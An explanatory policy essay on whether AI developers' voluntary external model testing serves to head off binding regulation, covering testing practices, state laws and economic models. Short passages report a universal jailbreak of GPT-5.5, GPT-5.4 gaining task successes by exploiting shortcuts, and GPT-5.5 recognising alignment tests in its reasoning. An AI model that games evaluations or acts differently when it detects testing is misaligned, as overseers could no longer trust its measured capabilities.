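# Voluntary external model testing as a strategy to forestall binding AI regulation

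## What voluntary external testing is and what a law would change

In voluntary external testing, people outside an AI company test its models under an arrangement the company can refuse or end without breaking the law. The companies concerned are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which build the most capable general-purpose models. They often give outside testers access to a model before releasing it, which is called *pre-deployment access*.

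Voluntary external testing grew from 2023 onward with almost no basis in statute. Meanwhile, legislators in several US states, the United Kingdom and the European Union argued over binding regulation, meaning statutes (or rules made under them) that impose duties on developers and penalties for breach. One possible explanation for developers' cooperation is that they hope a record of voluntary testing will prevent, delay or weaken a law that would compel it. How much they would gain depends on how far a legal duty would differ from what they already do, which varies from point to point.

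### What testers do with a model

In a dangerous-capability test, the tester tries to establish the most a model can do in a field where misuse could cause great harm, such as biology or hacking. The tester gives the model tasks, tools and a "harness" (the software around a model that lets it work over many steps) and measures how often it succeeds. The score depends heavily on the effort put into the test, so a hurried test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking exercise by UK AISI, the British government's testing institute. In that exercise, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

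Scores can also come out too high. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 after human reviewers threw out successes the model had gained by exploiting shortcuts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and making evaluations compulsory will not remove that difficulty.

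In safeguard testing, testers act as attackers and try to get past the refusals, filters and monitors that a developer places around a model. When UK AISI's experts attacked GPT-5.5, they found a "universal jailbreak", a single attack pattern that got the model to produce prohibited hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

Other tests concern the model's own conduct, such as deceiving its overseers or deliberately doing badly in an evaluation. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies such behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. In 52% of samples, however, its reasoning traces, the record of its intermediate steps, showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, against none in the comparison condition. OpenAI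 chose to supply those traces, and without them Apollo would have seen only the reassuring answers.

### Who the testers are and how they get access

Two government institutes test models by agreement, and neither can compel a developer to hand one over. The United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 (UK AISI throughout). The United States AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year. The US institute relies on agreements with individual companies. It signed the first in August 2024 and extended them to more developers in 2026.

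Non-profits such as METR, specialist laboratories such as Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and individual experts recruited by developers work alongside them. OpenAI named both institutes and all three organisations in its reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. It also said that the outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model) as well as the final launch candidates.

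OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the terms. By default, testers get the version OpenAI intends for the public. Where a test needs more, the company has provided direct access to reasoning traces and supplied models without safety mitigations. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment does not depend on the result. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

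OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with testers. Under these contracts, confidential information includes the outputs of any unreleased model, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The contracts create enforceable duties, but in the excerpts these fall almost entirely on the tester, and none requires OpenAI to offer its next model for testing.

Some of what developers call third-party assessment is a review of the developer's own experiments, with no new testing. OpenAI took this approach for its open-weight gpt-oss models, saying that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure to run such experiments themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can complement but not replace a company's internal safety processes.

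### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Three sets of public commitments frame the whole arrangement.

In July 2023 seven US companies agreed to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised "internal and external red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and said they would draw on independent experts for every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing frontier. They did not name a tester, set terms of access or accept a penalty. The Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), reported on the day of the announcement that the companies had left open who would audit the technology or hold them accountable. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, and the Biden administration called them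 "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

The next promise came at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 2 November 2023 ten countries, the European Union and the leading developers endorsed the statement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They agreed that models should be tested before and after deployment, and governments accepted a growing role in seeing that external evaluations happen. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "historic agreement" to test models before release and argued that companies should not "mark their own homework". But no company committed to handing over a particular model or to meeting a deadline. As a result, by April 2024 three of four major developers had still not given the British institute pre-release access, according to a Politico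 report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Sixteen companies then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists others that joined by February 2025. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, goes further than its predecessors in one respect, as signatories pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance. Its terms on outside testing are weaker. Signatories affirmed external red-teaming as a best practice, but agreed to consider the results of external evaluations only "as appropriate" and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risk. A company could meet the latter requirement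 by explaining that outsiders take no part. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report, welcomed the pledges in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

### Five things an agreement leaves open

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer decides whether to have each model tested. A statute can instead impose the duty on a whole class of models. For example, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations whose developer had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. The duty can still have exceptions. The European Union's Code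 of Practice, which companies choose whether to sign, requires outside evaluation unless the model resembles one already judged safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

None of the three sets of commitments specifies a minimum for how deep or how early a tester's access must be. A tester who gets the finished product a few days before launch can do much less than one who spends weeks with a version stripped of its safeguards. A legislature could set a minimum for how long testers have access, which versions of the model they get and whether they receive its reasoning traces, but it would have to update these requirements as methods change.

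A developer that picks and pays its own tester can avoid a demanding one, and making the test compulsory does not by itself prevent this. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal that would require independent evaluators but let developers hire them. A law that solved the problem would have a public body choose the tester, or at least license those eligible.

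When testing is voluntary, the company can control what is published. OpenAI's contracts, for example, let testers publish only after the company approves. A company has legitimate reasons to check a report for trade secrets or for instructions that would help an attacker, and OpenAI has approved reports by METR and Apollo Research. But the public cannot tell how many findings were left unpublished. A statute can require publication and limit redactions to stated grounds.

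Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides **what follows from a bad result**. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its ability to find security vulnerabilities, and gave access only to vetted organisations. That was consistent with the Seoul pledge, but no authority could have compelled the decision, as CSIS observes, and another company might have decided differently. A law could make the most difference here, by forbidding release until the developer has dealt with the danger. American legislators have been reluctant to go that far. An earlier version of New York's law would have barred the deployment of high-risk models, but legislators removed that provision.

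### One release under four regimes

Laws on outside testing differ in what they require. A *testing mandate* requires the developer to have outsiders test the model. A *disclosure mandate* requires it only to publish whether, and perhaps how, outsiders tested the model. The two are easy to confuse in political debate because both are called "AI safety laws". A developer can endorse a disclosure mandate without accepting compulsory testing, and a bill can lose its testing clause and still pass as a weaker disclosure law.

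Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and plans to release it in May. A skilled attacker could defeat the model's safeguards against hacking, but nobody at the company knows this.

Under a purely voluntary agreement, the developer may send an early version to a government institute and a non-profit. If one of them finds the weakness in April, the developer can repair it, postpone the launch or go ahead regardless. It can also skip outside tests if it decides the schedule leaves no room for them. Skipping them would be legal, though it might break a public promise and lose the company some goodwill.

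California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, are disclosure mandates. According to CSIS, both leave outside evaluation optional but require developers to disclose whether they used it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. Under these laws, the developer in the example may report that no outsider tested the model and release it in May with the weakness undiscovered. Customers, journalists and legislators can then see that the company skipped outside testing and compare it with rivals that used outside testers.

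Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require developers to retain an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. The act also sets requirements for auditor access, reporting and publication, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The annual audits assess compliance with the law, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, so CSIS overstates the requirement when it counts it as a hard obligation to use third-party evaluation. Developers must publish redacted reports of the audits. If the developer in the example had promised in its safety framework to commission an outside attack test before every release, and had not done so, the auditor should notice. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million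 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. If the framework contained no such promise, the developer could pass the audit with the weak safeguard still in place, because the auditor checks the company's conduct against its obligations and does not attack the model.

The Massachusetts Senate voted in July 2026 for something closer to a true testing mandate. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that independent evaluators would review the catastrophic risks of leading developers' models at least every 120 days, whatever the developers' own guidelines required. They would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared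 the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and reassembling it.

Under that plan, an outsider would at least have to examine the model in the example, and the public would see the findings. But reviews would happen every 120 days rather than before each launch, so the May release might fall between them, although OpenAI warns that the reviews would slow some releases. The state also could not use the findings to halt development. The plan is not law. The House version of the bill lacks the testing provision, and as of 6 December 2026 negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed on a text, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. If they do not finish by 5 January 2027, the bill dies with the session.

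## The forestalling hypothesis and how to test it

The forestalling hypothesis is that frontier developers voluntarily let outsiders test their models partly to prevent, delay or weaken binding regulation. They and their trade associations then point to the testing when they argue against particular bills. Legislators who accept the argument pass no law, or pass a later or weaker one than they otherwise would have.

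The strongest form of the hypothesis is compatible with genuine testing and with motives other than avoiding law. A developer may learn a great deal from UK AISI's attacks on its safeguards and also value the arrangement because it influences legislators. Genuine testing would forestall binding law better than a sham would, because a sceptical legislator who looked into it would find that the testing was real. Evidence that outside testers have found serious flaws therefore does not refute the hypothesis.

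The forestalling hypothesis predates frontier AI. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) argued that firms can use modest voluntary rules as a political strategy against stricter public ones. Malhotra wrote for Stanford GSB (2019) that these rules signal to citizens, activists and politicians that the firms are solving the problem themselves, so costly regulation is unnecessary. In research on tobacco, *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* adds that voluntary schemes fill the space that regulation would occupy and bring companies closer to officials.

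Critics suspected something similar within days of the White House commitments of July 2023. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at UC Berkeley, said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023), Griffin, then head of public policy at Mozilla, saw "tried-and-true efforts at deflection" alongside some positive first steps, and welcomed the White House's support for red-teaming.

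In September 2024, days after OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share new models with US AISI before release, Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, made a more direct statement to GZERO Media (2024): "This is a very standard response to expected regulation." He added that "it's always tough to know how voluntary any of this is". The first remark only partly supports the hypothesis, because a company that expects regulation may be trying to stop it or preparing to comply with it. And if officials pressed the companies to sign, the agreements may reflect the government's strategy more than the companies'.

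Six days after the Tech Brew article, Nonnecke also argued against the cynical reading. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) pointed out that testing and reporting would generate documents that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could use against the companies. A law forcing companies to open their models might also fail in court. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a court struck down a Maryland law on political advertising because it compelled online platforms to speak. If Nonnecke is right, the realistic alternative to the commitments in 2023 was years of litigation, and the government gave up little by accepting them.

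### Three claims that can come apart

The hypothesis combines three claims:

- The *motive claim* is that developers offer testing partly because they want to avoid law.
- The *use claim* is that developers or their trade associations cite voluntary testing when they argue against a law.
- The *effect claim* is that voluntary testing made a law less likely, later or weaker than it would have been.

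Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a company's board approves a testing agreement because it fears a licensing bill. The legislature passes the bill unchanged a week later, before the company's lobbyists have mentioned the agreement to anyone. In this case, only the motive claim is true.

Suppose engineers arranged the tests only to find security holes. Two years later, a trade association cites the tests in a letter opposing a bill, and legislators pass the bill as written. The use claim is true because the association used the tests to argue against regulation, but the claims about motive and effect are false.

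The effect claim can be true on its own, even if nobody in the industry planned the effect. For example, a developer might commission tests for engineering reasons, and its lobbyists might never mention them. A committee chair could still read a government institute's report on the model, decide that the problem is being handled, and drop a testing requirement from a bill.

The use claim can be harder to test when outsiders make the industry's argument on its behalf. *Starting with private sector commitments will help the US* (2023), published in July by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the White House commitments and urged the administration to encourage the European Union to follow its lead and avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as the proposed AI Act. This is almost word for word the argument that the use claim attributes to industry, but it came from neither a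 developer nor a trade association, and it is not evidence of why the seven companies signed.

The claim that voluntary testing forestalled regulation is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what legislators would have done without the testing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggested to Tech Brew that the White House may have sought voluntary commitments because a split Congress limited what the White House could regulate. If so, a federal law was unlikely even without the commitments.

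Experiments can at least show whether voluntary measures could reduce demand for regulation. Malhotra and colleagues tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Because the experiments measured attitudes to environmental rules, they make it plausible that voluntary testing forestalls AI regulation but don't show that it has done so for any AI bill.

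Voluntary testing might also hasten the law that developers hope it will hold off. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, set out two competing hypotheses: that public support for a law falls once companies adopt the practice it would require, and that support rises. One reason to expect the second result for AI testing is that voluntary tests train testers and improve methods, which makes the practice easier to codify as a legal duty. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) judged that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for frontier models, but that it might help build the infrastructure formal regulation needs. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), called the White House commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

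### Four strategies that resemble forestalling

A company may simply be **complying early** with a law it expects to pass whatever it does. Testing now lets it spread the cost and learn the methods before penalties apply. Public documents often fit this explanation as well as they fit forestalling. For example, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) repeats a pledge to keep the commitments until regulation replaces them. A company could sign that pledge whether it was preparing for regulation or hoping it never arrived. Companies' lobbying is more revealing, since a company that is only preparing has no need to tell legislators that its testing makes the law unnecessary.

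Other companies **shape a law they accept**. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI, welcomed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a common national baseline. Such a developer wants a statute, preferably one close to its existing practice. Shaping becomes forestalling when the developer uses its voluntary testing to get a weaker statute than legislators would otherwise have passed. Researchers need the bill's successive drafts to tell the two apart, because the final text may look the same either way.

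A developer may also seek **a weak federal law that displaces state laws** (federal preemption). This strategy aims to pass a statute, though possibly to get rid of stricter ones. Voluntary testing by a federal institute can support it by letting the developer argue that the federal government is already dealing with the issue. When OpenAI signed its agreement with US AISI, its chief executive Sam Altman wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level". GZERO Media took this as an implied rebuke to California, whose legislature had passed the AI safety bill SB 1047 the day before the agreement was announced. But Altman's post is consistent both with preferring federal rules to state rules and with preferring no rules at all.

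The last of the four is **self-regulation that government delegates and supervises**. The standard example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, so they cannot escape a FINRA fine by resigning and continuing the same business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can review its disciplinary decisions.

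Voluntary model testing lacks this compulsion. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a purely self-regulatory body can bind its members but not a company that declines to join. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes an arrangement closer to the financial model, in which a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. Google has also proposed a FINRA-like body for AI. Industry often calls both kinds of arrangement self-regulation, but a developer that asks for the government-supervised kind is asking for a form of binding regulation.

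BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) makes a similar distinction about the US executive order of June 2026, under which developers may give the government limited access to models before release. It argues that such review lets developers and the government exchange information, while accountability also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The distinction is sound, though BBB National Programs has an interest in it because it runs industry self-regulation schemes.

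### Rival explanations for voluntary testing

Developers have at least six other reasons to let outsiders in.

- **Finding real flaws.** Outside testers catch weaknesses that the developer's own staff missed, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5.
- **Government expertise.** State institutes can draw on knowledge of weapons and hacking, some of it classified, that a company cannot easily hire.
- **Customers' trust.** Businesses are more willing to buy a model if someone other than its seller has examined it, and Brundage and colleagues report a similar need for verification among investors and insurers.
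- **Liability.** A record of outside testing may help a company show in court that it took reasonable care.
- **Staff pressure.** Employees who worry about dangerous models may protest or leave if the company skips tests.
- **Competition over reputation.** A developer that publishes no outside results looks careless beside a rival that does.

Some of these reasons appear in the developers' own commitments. The White House text, as quoted in ASIS International's *Major Tech Companies Commit to Voluntarily Regulate Development of AI*, links red-teaming to successful products, public confidence and national security. It does not mention avoiding legislation, but nobody would expect that in a document negotiated with the White House.

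The six reasons are compatible with the motive claim, which is only that avoiding law is *part* of why developers offer testing. Evidence supports the claim only if it includes something that the other reasons alone would not produce.

### What the hypothesis predicts

If developers offer testing to avoid law, access should rise and fall with the regulatory threat, meaning how likely they think a costly law is to pass if they do nothing. Access should widen as a serious bill advances and narrow when it fails. Evidence against this motive would be that developers gave testers earlier or deeper access during a long period with no law in prospect, or that access did not change while a bill came close to passing.

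This is difficult to measure because, as Brundage and colleagues found, developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Promises are a poor substitute measure, since an announcement can influence legislators even if little access follows. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Anthropic agree to send models to US government*, Nicole Gill of the campaign group Accountable Tech said that both companies had a record of promises followed by "very little action".

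Capability is also a confounder. A model that is good at hacking frightens legislators and gives engineers a reason to seek outside help, so the threat of regulation and outside access can rise together without one causing the other. In summer 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), fears about cyberattacks pushed the Trump administration into improvised regulation twice, over models from Anthropic and then OpenAI. Any extra testing at that time could have been a response to the threat of regulation or to the engineers' need for help. A better test would be whether a developer gave more access to the same model in a country where a law was close than in one where it was not.

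**Developers should cite their testing when they lobby**, because it can't persuade legislators who don't know about it. This prediction follows directly from the use claim and indirectly from the motive claim. It would count against the prediction if developers' letters attacked testing bills on other grounds, such as cost or conflicting state rules, and never mentioned existing tests. A few citations would prove little about motive, but a complete absence across several major bills would be hard to explain if testing were a political strategy.

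**The hypothesis predicts that developers will oppose laws requiring the testing they already do.** Such a law would add little to the testing costs of a company that already tests every model. If the company still opposes it, it may be protecting its freedom to stop testing. Developer support for such laws would count against the prediction, and there is some. Axios reported in July 2026 that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before public release.

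It is easy for a chief executive to support the general idea, however. A developer's response to a particular bill with penalties is a stronger test. Even then, the developer may oppose the bill because of a liability clause or a reporting deadline unrelated to testing. Opposition is most informative when the bill would require testing close to what the developer already does, and the developer's stated objections are to that requirement.

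Finally, the hypothesis predicts that **developers will withdraw access once the threat of regulation has gone**. Continued access would count against the motive claim, especially when it is costly or embarrassing to the developer, but it would not be conclusive, because a cautious company might keep testing in case the threat returned. Withdrawal can also have other causes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that laboratories revise their commitments unilaterally and that when one weakens its standards, competition pushes others to follow. Researchers would have to use timing to separate these causes. A withdrawal soon after a bill fails, with no new pressure from rivals, fits forestalling better than one in the middle of a race to release.

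Another check is whether a developer encourages its competitors to test their models. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes worked best when the whole industry joined, so a developer trying to forestall a law should want its competitors to take part. A developer that tests to gain a reputation for safety has less reason to recruit them, since it benefits from standing out.

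These predictions all concern what developers do. The effect claim needs evidence about legislators, such as a sponsor who removes a testing clause and gives existing agreements as the reason. If a bill fails and the people who stopped it consistently cite other objections, that case offers little support for the effect claim, however often lobbyists mentioned testing.

### Why public letters seldom reveal motive

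A letter to a legislator is good evidence for the use claim because it has a date, a signatory and a target, and anyone can check whether it cites voluntary testing. But it may not show why the company adopted testing, since lobbyists use whatever arguments are available, including programmes that began years earlier for other reasons. A company that did adopt testing to avoid a law would also have good reason not to say so where legislators could read it, because the testing would persuade them only if they believed the company was trying to solve the problem.

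General suspicion of companies' motives does not show that they volunteer for testing to forestall regulation. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) quotes the Harvard lobbying scholar Mark Fagan, who started "from the premise" that nobody who enters a policymaker's office is an altruist. That premise is sensible for officials, but it applies equally whether a company wants customers' trust, protection from lawsuits or a weaker law.

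Studies of the tobacco industry offer examples of better evidence. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* (Nakkash and Lee, 2009) describes a 1995 message, found in the industry's internal documents, from Charles Hay of the Middle East Tobacco Association. Hay wanted a voluntary marketing code that the companies could use as "a demonstration of responsibility" with the government if it proposed further legislation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) reports that, in Britain, a 1989 planning document showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements were ineffective. The companies promoted them to keep out mandatory rules and gain credibility with governments.

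Even with these documents, the industry's motives may have been mixed and the code's effect is uncertain. A former president of Lebanon's advertising association told Nakkash and Lee that the leading cigarette companies favoured advertising limits because the limits would stop newcomers from taking market share. A draft law stalled in October 1998, two years after the industry approved its code, and Nakkash and Lee treat this as apparent confirmation that the code worked. But advertising agencies were also lobbying hard against restrictions, so the code may not have stopped the law.

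For AI testing, comparable evidence would be board minutes, internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit, or sworn testimony from the people who negotiated access. Without it, the claim about motive has to rest on when developers granted access and how they respond to bills that would require the testing they already allow voluntarily.

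## Why avoiding a law could be worth the cost of testing

Economists have long modelled why a company might restrain itself to avoid a law, usually with pollution as the example. In their models, whether forestalling the law is profitable depends mainly on how likely the law is and what the company's rivals do. The costs and benefits below are illustrative unless attributed to a named work.

### Why legislators might settle for less

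Suppose a testing law would be worth 60 to the public, and that drafting it, winning votes and overcoming opposition would cost 50. Legislators would pass it, because the public would be 10 better off. If developers start testing voluntarily and this delivers 15 of the 60, the law would add only 45. That is less than the cost of 50, so legislators drop the law, and developers have avoided it by supplying a quarter of its benefit.

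Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) formalize this reasoning in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*. In their model, a regulator decides how hard to push a bill, and each additional point of probability that it passes takes more effort than the last. The regulator stops when the extra effort is no longer justified by what the law would achieve beyond what the company already does. Voluntary action narrows that gap, so the regulator pushes less and the law becomes less likely. The model derives the effect claim from assumptions about regulators, not observations of them.

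*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents the best-known model, in which the public gives up on seeking a law. Companies first choose how far to cut pollution. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to organise, which costs each of them a fixed amount. If they do, both sides lobby and the government may require a further cut. Finally, the companies compete in the market. Because consumers would have to pay to campaign for a law, companies can deter them with a smaller cut than the law would require, as long as consumers end up no worse off than if they had campaigned.

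Forestalling works when the cost to consumers of organising is neither very high nor very low. If it is very high, consumers will never campaign, so companies have no reason to act. If it is very low, companies may need to make such a large cut to satisfy consumers that they would rather fight. Similarly, better-funded campaign groups would push AI developers into more voluntary testing only up to a point, after which developers might do better to oppose the bill and offer nothing.

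Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in American data. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation restricted them. Releases per dollar of industrial output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The economists used membership as a proxy for the threat of regulation, but it may also reflect how much local customers and employees dislike pollution, and companies might cut releases to satisfy those people without fearing a law.

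### Whether the public loses

In the example, the public is better off without the law, because voluntary testing gives it a net benefit of 15 and the law would have given it 10. Voluntary testing also spares everyone the expense of a political fight. If legislators judge correctly, they will drop the law only when testing is worth more than 10 to the public, so dropping it cannot leave the public worse off.

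Maxwell and colleagues proved more generally that when companies forestall a law, both they and consumers do better than if they had fought over it, provided that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works. Pollution can still be further from the ideal level than it would have been under the law.

The model assumes that a company's cut is binding, for example because the company has built it into its production technology. Voluntary testing does not meet this assumption, because a developer can stop offering access once the bill has failed, leaving the public with neither the 15 nor the 10. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, in May 2025, no outside body could object or impose consequences. The public also loses if legislators overrate the testing.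 If they value it at 15 when it is worth 4, they give up a net benefit of 10 to keep 4.

Voluntary testing can matter even if it only delays a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models activism, self-regulation and law, found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, studied a different arrangement, in which a regulator negotiates with a polluter under the threat of a law. They followed it with a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). They found that with a single company, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. Suppose a company faces a 40% chance of a law that would cost it 100. It expects to lose 40, so it should accept any agreement that costs less than 40 and removes the threat. The regulator also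 gains, because it gets something for certain and avoids the cost of legislating.

If the law had only a 10% chance of passing, the same company would pay no more than 10. A stronger threat generally leads to a better agreement. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the socially ideal level, though Segerson and Miceli stress that this is not guaranteed.

Segerson and Miceli took the probability of a law as given, while Fleckinger and Glachant let it depend on what the company does. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a company that acts on its own before negotiations begin makes a law less likely, so it can negotiate a weaker agreement. This early action makes society worse off if an agreement follows, but better off if the regulator's only option is a law. In the United States, developers made public promises in July 2023, and the first access agreements with US AISI followed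 in August 2024. The model gives a reason to suspect that the promises weakened the government's bargaining position, although US AISI is not a regulator and had little to threaten developers with anyway.

### What a developer gains, and when it stops gaining

Voluntary testing can save developers money if it makes a costly law less likely. Suppose a law would cost each developer 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, so each expects to lose 40. If they all test, at a cost of 5 each, the chance falls to 30% and the expected loss to 30. Including the cost of testing, each developer then expects to lose 35, which is 5 less than without testing.

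The cost of testing includes more than the testers' fees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

Now suppose the political mood changes and the chance of a law falls to 10%. If testing still removes a quarter of the risk, it lowers the chance by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 to each developer. Testing still costs 5, so it is no longer worth doing just to avoid the law. With these numbers, developers break even when the chance of a law is 20%.

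This reasoning underlies the prediction that access should shrink when the threat of law recedes. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) reports a similar view among some scholars of pollution control, who have argued that voluntary schemes are most likely to work under a strong regulatory threat.

But the relationship need not be so smooth. In a model by Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, a campaign group decides whether to pay for a push for legislation, which then succeeds with probability *p*. The industry can keep the group out by acting voluntarily at the level

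*V* = *M* − *k*/*p*,

where *M* is the level the law would require and *k* is the cost of the campaign. The industry's costs rise with the square of what it does, so going halfway costs a quarter as much as going all the way.

The table applies these formulas to a case in which the campaign would cost the group a tenth of what the law would be worth to it.

| Chance that the law passes if the group campaigns | Voluntary action needed, as a share of what the law would require | Cost of that action, as a share of the law's cost | Expected cost of waiting, as a share of the law's cost | What the industry does |
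|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 0 | 0, because the group stays out | nothing |
| 15% | 33% | 11% | 15% | acts voluntarily |
| 40% | 75% | 56% | 40% | waits for the law |
| 90% | 89% | 79% | 90% | acts voluntarily |

When a law is unlikely, a small voluntary step is enough to keep the group out. When a law is almost certain, the industry would have to bear most of the cost anyway, so it may as well act first. When a law is moderately likely, keeping the group out would take more than the industry is willing to do. In this example, a fall in the threat of a law from 40% to 15% would increase voluntary action. So if developers' access agreements expanded while a law became less likely, that would count against the simple version of the motive claim but would not rule out forestalling.

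Lyon and Maxwell also found that companies may do more when they are unsure how much a campaign would cost a group, because they want to deter even one that can campaign cheaply. They suggested that this explains why American companies voluntarily cut greenhouse gases while the Bush administration rejected mandatory cuts.

Past spending also matters. A developer that has already hired staff to work with testers and built secure ways to share its models might pay only 2 for the next round. It would then keep testing at a 10% threat, even though it would not have started testing at that level.

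### The temptation to let rivals do the testing

The developers' net gain of 5 depends on their all testing. Suppose there are five of them and each one's testing lowers the chance of a law by 2 points. A developer that tests alone saves 2 and spends 5, so it loses 3. If the other four are testing, the chance of a law is 32%, and a developer that stays out expects to lose 32. If it joined them, it would expect to lose 30 from the law and spend 5 on testing, 35 in all. Every developer is better off if all five test than if none does, but each would rather leave the testing to the others.

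This free-rider problem is a serious objection to the forestalling hypothesis. Any company's testing helps protect the whole industry from the law, including companies that refuse to test. With these numbers, a developer would test alone only if doing so cut the chance of a law by more than 5 percentage points. A very prominent company might manage that, since legislators watch it more closely. Other companies would need a different reason to test alone, such as finding flaws or winning customers.

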